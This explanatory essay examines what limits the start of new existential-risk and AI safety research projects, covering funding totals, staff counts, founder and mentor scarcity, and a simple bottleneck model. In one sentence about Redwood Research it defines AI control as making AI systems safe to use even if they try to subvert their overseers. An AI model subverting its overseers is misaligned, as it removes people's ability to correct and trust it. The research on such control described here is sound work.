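# What limits how many valuable existential-risk research projects get started

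## What it means to call project starts the bottleneck

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Researchers in this field mainly study the risks from advanced artificial intelligence, pandemics and nuclear war. The field is young and small. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and closed in 2024. It is one of the earliest centres in the hand-built dataset behind *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026).

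People who work on existential risk have long disagreed about why more good research does not get started. Some think that starting projects is itself the step that limits progress, a view that goes back at least to a 2018 report on the field's bottlenecks. Others blame a shortage of founders, worked-out ideas, people who can assess grant proposals, or money. Several of these explanations can sound right at once, partly because "bottleneck" has both a strict and a loose meaning, and partly because "project" covers work that begins in quite different ways.

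### The field's staff and money

Most of the resources go to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025, with 86 percent of it for AI and 7 percent for biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The best staff estimates cover only AI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 400 for 2022. These people work at AI companies (an estimated 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind), government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, universities and nonprofits. More than half of the technical groups in the dataset have five people or fewer.

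These numbers are rough. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he or she calls an intuitive guess. The estimates for past years are all higher than in the 2022 version, and one commenter inferred from this that the current count might be 50 to 100 percent too low, which would put technical staff at 900 to 1,200. A change in method weakens that inference, because the new version gives each organisation its present size in every year since its founding. Still, other commenters thought that dozens of organisations were missing. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field, explains that a better count is hard to produce because some people hold posts at several organisations and some organisations devote only a fraction of their work to AI.

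The fullest public list of AI safety funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both sums are approximate because some grants pass through two funders and appear twice. The 2026 figure also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which has not yet published a list of its AI grants. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and is financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total.

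Coefficient Giving's own figures, published in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), use a narrower category that covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Commitments in this category rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Commitments in August 2026 came to $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. The funder's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million to $65 million, and then to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

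Philanthropy is only one source of funding. In the grants that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* itemises, government money overtook philanthropic money around 2023. AI companies also pay for their own safety teams, and none of these totals include that spending.

### Three things that people call a project

A project is a defined piece of work with a person or team responsible for it. It starts when they begin sustained work with enough resources to carry on. We include this requirement because false starts are common in the field. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes many websites that contain only a statement of the problem and a contact address.

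Much research begins as a new study or agenda inside an existing team. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, pioneered work on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. Coefficient Giving recently committed more than $70 million over two years to let Redwood expand. A researcher starting another agenda there needs time, computing power and a manager's agreement, but not a legal entity, a board or a first grant.

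Independent research begins with one person or a few people outside any such team. The 2021 essay *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* discusses research in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It lists reasons why people who could try independent research start late or never. Some cannot reduce their paid hours. Some have trouble finding a question that is both important and suited to them, or choosing among several. Some fear they will do poor work without a mentor, and some feel they lack permission to begin.

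Founding an organisation is the most visible kind of start, and new organisations vary enormously in size. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. MATS, which trains people for research careers in AI safety, started as a side project of some students around Stanford. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its first grant to MATS, in 2019, was $250,000, and the first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people.

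Most of the evidence on what limits project starts concerns new organisations. A new organisation has a name, a founding date and often a public grant, so people can count it. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records 24 foundings in 2024 and 7 in 2025, but cautions that these counts partly reflect how thoroughly its author searched each year. Two researchers who begin an agenda inside a laboratory usually leave no comparable record until they publish. Findings about founders of organisations may therefore not apply to a scientist who wants to start a new line of work at a place that already pays her salary.

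### From idea to surviving project

A project has to pass through several stages and can stop at any of them. The order can vary. A founder may bring the idea, or a funder may have the idea and look for a founder.

A project begins with an idea, and this step fails if nobody competent notices the gap or if the gap is not worth filling. Some gaps are well known but remain unfilled. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a 2025 post by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, says that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them. Its examples include policy work in countries the field has neglected and better model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave.

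Scoping turns the idea into a plan. For a study, that means breaking the question into parts, finding prior work, and deciding who would use the answer and how. *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* describes researchers who spend much of their time on scoping and do it badly, so their finished work answers a less useful question than it might have. In the comments, a reader quotes Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at what was then Open Philanthropy, on applicants who have a vague idea and need help sharpening it, structuring the project and finding a team. When a proposal like that stalls, slow grant assessment may appear to be the cause even though the problem arose earlier, during scoping.

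The plan then needs a founder, the person who takes responsibility for starting and leading the project, whether inside or outside an existing organisation. Suitable people often have good jobs already. A funder that practises active grantmaking identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and recruits someone to lead it. According to the same post on founders, the last step is to persuade the candidate to take the money and build the project. The funder reshapes the project around that person's strengths, but the candidate can still turn it down.

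Vetting is the assessment of whether a proposal and its team deserve funding. In passive grantmaking, assessors consider only the applications and renewals that come to them. Good proposals can fail at this stage because the assessor has no time or cannot judge the subject. Jan Kulveit, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that grantmakers often lack experience of the subject and have to ask experts, and that the few people with final authority are often very busy with other work. A founder's reputation shortens the process. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up. Assessors have much less evidence for judging a founder without a track record.

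A favourable assessment does not guarantee funding. In a 2026 round of grantmaking.ai, a small initiative housed at Manifund, 581 applicants competed for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received grants. Projects also need access to funders. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to move about $100 million in 2026, accepts no unsolicited requests. The size of the available grants must also suit a project's stage. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants, gives $20,000 to $200,000 to get a new project going, whereas seed funding in Coefficient Giving's programme for founders runs from $2 million to $20 million. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that large grants to established organisations depend on the small grants that got those organisations started. If small grants become scarce, the effect may appear only years later,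 as a shortage of organisations able to use large ones.

A project actually starts at launch, when the founder leaves a job, hires people, signs contracts and begins work. A project that has cleared every earlier stage can still fall through here if the founder has second thoughts or cannot find colleagues.

After launch, the project has to survive. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its philanthropic arm stopped paying, and according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety* some recipients had to return grants. The same dataset lists 31 foundings and 8 closures or changes of mission from 2024 to mid-2026. A low closure rate may mean that most new organisations do well or that funders seldom close weak ones, and the count alone cannot show which.

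### The strict meaning of a bottleneck

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output while increases in the other inputs would not. People in the debate often switch between two uses of this definition without saying so. In the first, project starts can be an input to the field's total output of valuable research. Calling starts the binding constraint then means that more starts would raise that output, while more money or staff for existing teams would not. In the second, project starts are the output, and they depend on ideas, founders, assessments and money. People who call founders the bottleneck are usually using the definition in this second way. Someone can agree with them and still deny that the field needs more starts.

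An invented example shows how the strict definition works. Suppose that a year offers 60 scoped ideas, 12 suitable founders, enough assessor time for 20 grant assessments, and money for 30 projects. Each start uses up one of each. The number of starts S is then the smallest of the four quantities:

S = min(ideas, founders, assessments, money) = min(60, 12, 20, 30) = 12

| Change from the first row | Founders | Assessments | Money for | Starts | What binds |
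|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 | 30 | 12 | Founders |
| 10 more assessments | 12 | 30 | 30 | 12 | Founders |
| 5 more founders | 17 | 20 | 30 | 17 | Founders |
| 8 more founders | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | Founders and assessments |
| 15 more founders | 27 | 20 | 30 | 20 | Assessments |

Marginal value is the extra impact from one more unit of an input, with everything else unchanged. If every start is equally valuable, a founder in the first row has a marginal value of one start, and an assessment, an idea or a further grant has a marginal value of zero. These values hold only near the present quantities. Five more founders would bring five more starts, but fifteen more would bring only eight, because there are only enough assessments for 20 founders and the last seven would have to wait.

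In the fourth row, founders and assessments run out at the same time, so increasing only one of them achieves nothing. A commenter on *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* described the same possibility with money and projects. If grantmakers have exactly enough money to fund every good project, then money and projects are both bottlenecks, and the field can do more good only with more of both.

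The example also assumes that assessors spend no time on proposals they will turn down. Suppose instead that 24 people apply, only 12 are suitable, and nobody can tell which before an assessment. Twenty assessments would then reach 10 of the 12 on average, leading to 10 starts, and four more assessments would add two. More assessor time now helps, even though the numbers of suitable founders and assessments are the same as in the first row. Real grant rounds look more like this version. For example, the grantmaking.ai round had about 18 applications for every grant.

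### When one input can stand in for another

The strict definition assumes that each start needs one founder and one assessment, and that neither can substitute for the other. Grantmaking doesn't fit this assumption, because the same people can work on both. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes a small group of advisers who both vet opportunities and create new ones by headhunting founders. Any time they don't need for vetting can go into headhunting.

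To see what this does to the example, suppose that the time for three assessments is enough to recruit one additional founder. (The ratio is invented, although the post on founders does say that active grantmaking takes much more staff time than the passive kind.) If assessors recruit x founders, there are 12 + x founders and time for 20 − 3x assessments. Starts are highest where the two are equal:

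12 + x = 20 − 3x, so x = 2 and S = 14

Now both inputs count. With four more founders at the outset, the same calculation gives 17 starts. With time for four more assessments it gives 15. Over this range the number of starts is

S = (3 × founders + assessments) ÷ 4

so that an additional founder is worth three quarters of a start and an additional assessment one quarter. Founders remain the scarcer input, but they are no longer a binding constraint in the strict sense, since assessor time has a positive marginal value as well. If money can hire more assessors or draw founders out of other jobs, money acquires a marginal value too. The question of which input is "the" bottleneck then has no answer. One can ask only how much each of them adds.

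This partly explains why a single funder can name several bottlenecks. Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a programme for founders, in September 2026, and on the programme's website it calls top talent the bottleneck to progress. In the announcement that month, it writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on increasing its own impact. In a March 2026 letter, its chief executive had written that the main bottlenecks in technical AI safety had moved from useful research paradigms to the availability of funding and talent.

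These claims would be hard to reconcile if each described a strict binding constraint. They can all be true as claims about marginal value, and some may be the same claim, since founders, researchers and grantmakers are all "talent". But evidence that more of one input would help does little to decide between rival diagnoses, because it is compatible with all of them. Deciding between them would require comparing how much each input would help at the margin, and funders' public statements rarely include that comparison.

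### Why the scarcest input may not be the one to add

A donor who has ranked the marginal values correctly still needs to know what each input costs. In the last version of the example, suppose that finding and preparing one more suitable founder costs $600,000 and the staff time for one more assessment costs $50,000. For $600,000, a donor can get either one founder, who adds three quarters of a start, or 12 assessments, which add three starts. Assessor time is the better purchase, even though founders are scarcer. A founder would be the better purchase only if finding and preparing one cost less than three times as much as an assessment.

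If starts require founders and assessments in fixed proportions and founders are scarce, funding more assessments would not increase the number of starts, but funding more founders would. A donor would still have to decide whether a start is worth $600,000. If the same money would produce more valuable research in an existing team, it is not worth spending on more founders.

Under Coefficient Giving's traditional approach, as its letter describes it, each additional dollar should do roughly the same amount of good wherever the funder spends it, and if it does not, money should move to the area with the higher return. But the letter adds that many of the funder's best grants were "deeply inframarginal", which the chief executive uses to mean far better than the weakest grants it was willing to make. These grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or had in effect incubated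 the organisation. Before that work there was nothing to fund, so comparing existing applications would not have revealed these opportunities.

Recruiting also takes grantmakers' time, which a grant's dollar figure does not show. Existing grantees that want to grow compete for that time with new organisations that need help getting started. According to the letter, new grantees take far more work per dollar at first but can bring larger gains in capacity and impact later. In 2026 the funder let its teams balance the two differently. Some mainly increased support for existing grantees, while others seeded organisations that could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028.

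## The case that too few projects are started

People who want more projects started argue that the field has a long list of useful things to do, many people who would like to do them and funders who would like to pay. Most of the things on the list still aren't happening, so they think somebody needs to start them. Coefficient Giving writes on its page for Project Tailwind that there are "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and that "institutions need founders". Its staff compare AI with older industries whose failures can cause serious harm. Aviation has incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and finance has independent auditors, but AI had nothing like them until recently.

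### The 2018 report

In 2018 Florent Berthet, a co-founder of EA France, and Oliver Bramford, a freelance digital marketing consultant, asked why a field with motivated people and, in their view, extensive funding was not achieving more. Working as volunteers, they reviewed the literature and interviewed more than 20 people, including staff of the Future of Humanity Institute and other research centres, people hoping to enter the field, and leaders of independent projects.

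In an early case for starting more projects, Berthet and Bramford ranked the lack of projects with high expected value as the second most urgent problem, after the lack of senior talent. They placed policy work and the training of junior people lower because, in their analysis, neither could get far without more senior staff and more good projects.

They thought the field had enough ideas. Experts had published many lists of possible projects, but nobody had an organised way of matching those ideas with suitable people and mentors. New projects also struggled to get money that was in principle available. Funders found small projects expensive to evaluate and often lacked confidence that they would do good, so they relied on networks of trust that favoured people who had been in the community longer. The two authors thought many valuable small projects probably went unfunded, though it was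 hard to tell which.

To fix this, they proposed a twelve-month effort in which leading organisations would write guidelines on what gives a project high expected value, build a central database of the most promising ideas, and train an incubation team to develop them. The team would consult funders and match the best people with the best projects. Eventually an online platform would guide applicants through planning step by step and let them score their own proposals.

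The evidence for the ranking is thin. Twenty-odd interviews can reveal the main complaints in a field, but not how much each problem holds it back. Berthet and Bramford found little quantitative data and describe their recommendations as subjective analysis of largely qualitative material, much of which they could not cite because they had promised anonymity. Readers therefore cannot check whether the people who complained about funding had mostly failed to get it for their own projects. Berthet and Bramford also had a commercial interest, because they had helped set up a consultancy, Good Growth, to carry out recommendations like these, and they asked funders to commission the work.

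They expected senior talent to remain the central bottleneck for no more than three years if the field acted at once. Eight years later, Coefficient Giving still calls top talent the bottleneck. This does not refute the forecast, which was conditional, but it is a reason to be cautious about any claim that the field will soon have the people it needs.

### Gaps that attract no good applications

Unlike Berthet and Bramford, a large funder sees which proposals come in. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, posted in December 2025, perhaps most of the useful activities in AI safety have no significant project devoted to them, mainly because Coefficient Giving and other funders do not receive promising applications for them.

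The gaps listed are fairly specific. One is software that would let a company develop and run its most advanced models almost entirely in a confidential computing environment, where hardware protects data even while a program is using it. Others are tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in real use, better ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis, and technology for verifying compliance with international AI treaties. According to a footnote, some work is already under way in some of these areas, but it is smaller in scale and less sophisticated than the author would like.

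Coefficient Giving can reliably report what it has and has not received, but it is less reliable on why. Capable people may not know about a gap, may know about it and prefer their present jobs, or may doubt that a funder would back them. The claim about "most" desirable activities is also hard to test, since anyone can lengthen the list and so raise the share that nobody is pursuing. The post was a job advertisement for a recruiter who would help find founders, so its author had a reason to stress how many were missing.

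Publishing a gap does not seem to get it filled. In 2023 a team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published 20 ideas for reducing existential risk, chosen from about 300. They included better information security at AI companies, technology for monitoring AI systems, and an ambitious database of AI incidents. Coefficient Giving's list of December 2025 has gaps in all three areas, although the specific projects differ and other organisations were already working on incident reporting in 2023. If a shared list of ideas were the main thing missing, as the 2018 proposals might suggest, the two lists would probably overlap less.

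Rethink Priorities also had ideas outside AI, such as finding customers for far-UVC systems, which use ultraviolet light to disrupt the spread of airborne pathogens indoors. Most firms that make these systems are small and have volatile demand. Steadier sales could keep them in business and bring down costs before a pandemic.

It is uncertain how many of these openings are real. Three researchers spent about 100 hours on the exercise and no more than about an hour on any one idea. They estimated a 40 percent chance that they would drop a given idea after another 5 to 10 hours of work, which would leave about 12 of the 20. They warned that a project's value would depend heavily on its founders. For some ideas, such as building up the AI policy field, they would have encouraged only a few well-placed people to try, because a badly run project could spread harmful ideas or damage the field's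 reputation.

### Researchers with nowhere to work

Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) bases its case on capable people who lack jobs in the field, rather than on work that nobody is doing. Hobbhahn was hiring for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation he had recently founded, and estimated that many more candidates met a reasonable standard than Apollo could hire, probably enough to staff a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field as a whole had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as jobs. The lower figure covers people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher figure covers those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship.

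Hobbhahn admitted that he had no solid method for this estimate. Still, a hiring round is more informative than a count of applicants, because someone has looked at the candidates. He did not think independent research could absorb them, because few people with a family or an established career will take the risk, and many work better in a team.

Hobbhahn also argued from the size of the task, in a section he labelled fairly speculative. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people and the Apollo programme 400,000. If making advanced AI safe is about as hard, the field, which he estimated at 100 to 500 people, has to grow roughly a thousandfold. If transformative AI is expected around 2040, that means growing tenfold every five years. He expected it by 2033 or earlier, so he wanted tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing organisations could manage tenfold growth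 in about four years, but that doing it in two would probably require new ones. Much of his case for new organisations therefore depends on how soon one expects transformative AI.

In his post, Hobbhahn suggested that starts might stall even when nothing is scarce, because funders may be waiting for good opportunities while potential founders, seeing that funding has become less certain, hesitate to create them. The formula in which starts equal the scarcest input leaves out this possibility. There could be enough ideas, founders, assessors and money for 30 projects, and the field might still start only 10 because funders and founders are waiting for each other. If this happens often, starting is a separate bottleneck, and the solution is for somebody to commit first. Hobbhahn suggested that funders announce a standard starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, for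 teams of up to five people.

But he offered the stand-off as a possibility and gave no examples of founders who had held back because of it. He also called his post "certainly biased", since he had just started an organisation himself.

### Why capable people might not become founders

Another explanation is that status, pay and access draw people into research who could instead build organisations, as Ryan Kidd (2025) argues in *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd, who co-leads the research training programme MATS, uses "founders" to mean people who start training programmes and advocacy groups as well as research laboratories.

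He argues first that founders and field-builders have multiplier effects, because they can recruit, train and place many researchers, while a researcher adds only one person's work. A commenter on Kidd's post added that an established organisation gains only the difference between the person it hires and the next-best candidate, whereas without a founder the organisation and all its jobs might not exist. This is partly right, but it overstates the founder's contribution if somebody else would have filled the same gap a little later, or if the staff would have done equally good work elsewhere.

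Kidd then explains why so few people take the role. Researchers in AI safety often have higher status, better pay and better access to offices and advisers than people who build organisations. The career organisation 80,000 Hours interviews founders on its podcast mainly when they also do research. Grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, which makes ambitious founders less confident of getting their support later. Kidd also thinks temperament matters, because the people most worried about catastrophe from AI tend to be sceptical, risk-averse and drawn to theory, and such people seldom start companies.

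In the comments, the head of Redwood Research gave some support to the point about status. He wrote that he is more motivated to do novel intellectual work than would be best for Redwood, and that social pressures within the community probably lead him to act less well. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, thought that founding an organisation already carries fairly high status, at least once the organisation seems to have some momentum. These views are compatible, because status that comes with momentum does little for someone who is deciding whether to leave a research job and has nothing to show yet.

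Kidd cites no survey or pay data for these claims. He describes the post as "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would like. He also declares an obvious conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, since programmes like his stand to gain status and money if readers accept his conclusion.

His recommendations have nevertheless gained support. He wanted funders to issue calls explicitly for new organisations, and Coefficient Giving has since launched Project Tailwind, which also employs talent scouts, pays for successful founder referrals and hosts pitch days with partners. The website AISafety.com added a page of help for founders in April 2026, largely at Kidd's suggestion. The announcement, *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, describes AI safety as "at least partly bottlenecked by a lack of orgs". This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because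 the people involved are closely connected. MATS alumni founded Apollo, and Coefficient Giving has funded MATS.

### What the MATS growth rates measure

The only figures Kidd gives as evidence are three growth rates. Applications to MATS are growing 2.2x a year from would-be mentors and 1.8x a year from would-be fellows, while what he calls deployed research talent is growing 1.25x a year. He would like the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. That requires growth of between 1.33x and 1.78x a year, whereas 1.25x would give only about a sixfold increase over the same period. He concludes that training programmes and founders are the primary constraints.

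The figures are not very firm. An early copy of the post gave 1.5x for mentor applications and showed fellow applications growing even faster, but in the revised version mentor applications grow faster. Neither version includes the underlying counts. Kidd doesn't define "deployed research talent", which could mean people who have come through MATS or everyone in the field. If it means the whole field, the rough staff estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 1.4x a year.

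If the rates are right, interest in MATS is growing much faster than the number of people who end up doing research, but several shortages could produce that gap. One possibility is a shortage of suitable applicants. AI has become fashionable and well paid, so many of the new applicants may be people no AI safety organisation would want to hire.

Another limit is a shortage of training places. In the discussion under his post, Kidd reports that MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025 (about 7 percent of those who completed every stage). The acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100 percent to 27 percent for the winter 2026 programme. A programme's acceptance rate will fall whenever applications grow faster than places, whatever limits the number of places.

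Money appears to be part of what limits the size of MATS. In a fundraising comment, Kidd wrote that MATS wanted to expand its summer and winter programmes in 2026 from 100 fellows to 120 each and add a third programme in the autumn, at $40,800 per additional fellow. The 40 extra summer and winter places would cost about $1.6 million and need no new founder. A programme's format also affects how many people it can take. SPAR, a remote programme that pays no stipends and accepts part-time participants, took about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that SPAR participants' average research impact is much lower than that of MATS fellows.

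If there were too few organisations, we would expect some people to finish MATS and then fail to find work in the field. There is little sign of this among its alumni, since 80 percent of those who took part before 2025 work on AI safety, according to the same fundraising comment. But MATS accepts a small fraction of its applicants, so this figure is not evidence about capable people who never got in. Hobbhahn's rejected job candidates are better evidence for a shortage of employers than the MATS growth rates are.

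Even Kidd's most ambitious target may not require many new organisations. Growing 100-fold in eight years means growing tenfold every four years, the pace Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing organisations could sustain. Hobbhahn was guessing, and Kidd may well disagree. But the growth rates alone don't show whether the field needs founders, more room in existing programmes or better applicants.

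### Five assumptions behind the view

The arguments above support different parts of the case. A general push for more project starts is the best way to increase valuable research only if five things are at least roughly true.

1. Good gaps remain unfilled. Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities support this with their lists, and Kidd adds that research areas such as AI control and AI governance could absorb many more people. Of the five assumptions it has the best support. A commenter on Kidd's post objected that when a field neglects something, the usual reason is that people do not see the neglect, so asking around for ideas will yield yet another company that tests AI models and miss the important gaps. Kidd answered that only three or four testing organisations of decent size exist, and that they have a great many models and dangers to cover. If he is right, useful starts need not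 be original ones.

2. People and money are idle or poorly used. Hobbhahn's hiring round is the main evidence on people. On money, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes millions of dollars that sit in an account for lack of staff to assess grants, which supports the assumption but points to a different remedy. Potential founders may be less idle than potential researchers. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme of MATS judged that 16 percent of the fellows they evaluated could found an AI safety organisation within a year, and about 10 percent of MATS alumni have in fact founded an organisation or a team. The two figures cover different groups, and the mentors' figure is only a judgement, but they do not suggest a large reserve of unused founders.

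3. Additional starts would be nearly as good as current ones. Hobbhahn's claim that many rejected candidates meet a reasonable standard supports this, as does Kidd's point that most smart people still work outside AI safety. Neither of them compares the projects that such people would start with those that already exist. Kidd is willing to accept somewhat less. He thinks that growth would raise total impact even if the average researcher became weaker, a claim that several commenters strongly dispute. On his version, additional projects only have to be worth more than the money and time they use.

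4. New projects add to existing work and do not merely replace it. Hobbhahn defends this directly. He considers the opportunity costs minimal, because many of the people whom new organisations would employ could not otherwise contribute, and some would join teams that make AI more capable. If an organisation failed, its staff could take what they had learned to another one. This is plausible for junior staff and much less so for founders. Project Tailwind is looking for exceptional people, and exceptional people usually have useful work already. The higher a funder sets its standard for founders, the less it can count on finding them idle.

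5. Starts respond to deliberate effort. Here the evidence consists mostly of testimony from people who succeeded. Kidd says that without a workshop run by Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports the field, in the winter of 2021–22 he would have found it hard to make the connections that helped MATS grow. In a testimonial for MATS, Hobbhahn says that Apollo would almost certainly not exist without it. Coefficient Giving reports that it has recruited founders for new organisations several times, with what the author of its December 2025 post considers great success. Such accounts leave out the people who had the same help and started nothing, and those who would have started anyway, so the records of incubators provide a better test. Kidd is careful about his own influence. To encourage founders at MATS he did little more than give a short talk in each programme and invite anyone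 interested to come and see him, and he expects that most of the alumni who went on to found something already wanted to.

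## The case that founders, senior researchers or good ideas are scarce

Funders have published lists of gaps, offered money to fill them and still received few good applications. One explanation is that plenty of work is worth doing but hardly anyone can lead it. Another is that capable people leave most of the listed gaps alone because they are too vague or too unimportant to be worth anyone's time.

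These explanations lead to different predictions. If leaders are scarce, there should be projects that experts endorse and funders would pay for but that have no one to run them, and more ideas would not get more projects started. If worthwhile ideas are scarce, capable people with funding should be failing to find projects worth starting, or should keep starting near copies of existing organisations. Recruiting more founders would then mostly increase the number of people looking for ideas.

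### What a founder has to be able to do

A founder in this field has to know the subject well enough to choose a problem, judge candidates and notice when results are wrong. A commercial start-up eventually learns from its customers whether its product is useful, but research on existential risk gets much less feedback. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, reports that one AI governance grantmaker said even people who work directly in political advocacy learn little about which of their actions helped.

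Founders also need good judgement about whether their work could cause harm. A biosecurity team may come across a method that would help someone build a weapon, and research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. When a reader of the 2018 report asked what "exceptionally good judgement" meant, Berthet and Bramford answered that it includes an intuitive grasp of the likely consequences of one's actions and the ability to think of ways a plan could go wrong. They thought the best test was to work with the person, and that it takes at least several months to tell how consistent someone's judgement is.

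The founder then has to build and run a team. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one* observes that researchers tend to lead research organisations even though founding one takes different skills. In the first year, the researcher often struggles with operations, which takes time from research that nobody else there can do. The author has 12 years' experience of early-stage nonprofits in other sectors but is new to AI safety, and invites correction on this point.

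How many people can do all of this depends on how often the abilities occur together. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. Suppose that 2,000 of them know the subject and, to invent two fractions, that one in ten has good enough judgement and one in ten could build a team. Then 20 people have both abilities if the two are unrelated, and 200 do if everyone who has one also has the other. Two founders who share the work could draw on a larger pool, with one supplying the judgement and the other the management. MATS mentors judged 16 percent of fellows capable of founding an organisation, so they either saw a good deal of overlap or had a lower standard in mind.

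The usual route into the field may shrink the overlap. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that incubators and funders look for credibility, which people mostly gain through a research career, and that this filters out those whose main strength is running things.

Some people who can lead don't want to. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Benjamin Todd (2024) summarised more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers, and noticed that former leaders were going back to direct work. A commenter guessed that they had become leaders because few others had the experience, and returned to what they enjoyed once the shortage eased. If so, fewer people are willing to be founders than are able to, which would fit the argument in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers more status than founders.

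### Mentors and managers

People usually learn to lead research by working under someone who already does. In 2021, *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* described organisations and funders that would pay for more research if they could trust people to do it well without much training or checking. Many suitable people could not get jobs because nobody had time to assess, train and manage them. Occasionally someone did impressive independent research and convinced an organisation that they were probably worth hiring, but still got no job because the organisation lacked managers or money.

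The author believed that many senior people would happily give a newcomer one or two half-hour calls, which suggests that there is plenty of goodwill but a shortage of sustained supervision. The account is based on observation and conversation, and the author lists the lack of systematic interviews as a weakness.

Three years later Todd thought mentoring and management were plausibly the biggest bottleneck again, because so many junior people had become interested in AI safety. He later added that several people had also mentioned a shortage of "people who can practically get stuff done". He could not name the people he had spoken to, so readers cannot judge his choice of sources.

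In the newest detailed account, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said the shortage of senior researchers sustains itself. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, however much money there is, so organisations hire people who need little supervision. Fewer juniors then get the experience they need to become senior researchers.

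The need for senior researchers to train juniors can tightly limit the field's growth. If each senior researcher can train two juniors at a time and training takes three years, the number of senior researchers can only triple every three years, or grow about 44% a year, even if nobody leaves and however many people apply. For the field to grow tenfold every two years, as Hobbhahn wanted, without lowering its share of experienced people, each senior researcher would have to bring nine juniors to seniority in that time.

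The field can escape the loop by separating management from research, since good research managers need not be great researchers, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out. Another way out is to bring in experienced people from elsewhere, some of whom are already trying to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, policy, law and other professions, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. These 13 cases don't show how many others are in the same position or how many could lead a project, but they are a reason to doubt that experience is as scarce as the field's vacancies suggest.

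### What employers say they need

In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said they find it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. For roles outside technical research, several respondents thought a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from a course or fellowship to be worth hiring.

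Other employers have higher requirements. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the main difficulty is finding people who can own and lead work independently and who care deeply about AI risk. BlueDot's composite profile of a research lead describes an established expert who scopes questions, organises the work, publishes the results and opens up new directions. Someone like that could probably found a project, so established and new organisations are competing for the same people.

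Job advertisements fit BlueDot's account better. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46 percent had senior titles and only 6 percent were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small, and a count on one day cannot show which posts employers struggle to fill.

Kairos, which runs AI safety talent programmes, makes the strongest claim that people are scarce. In April 2026, it wrote with the research centre Constellation, "Our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people." Kairos staff had spoken to about 30 senior leaders over six months. They list founders among the hardest roles to fill, along with generalists who can manage people and programmes. Many organisations told them that a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract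 hundreds of applicants, of whom between zero and five are qualified. By their count, about 20 fellowships train researchers and only about seven train anyone else.

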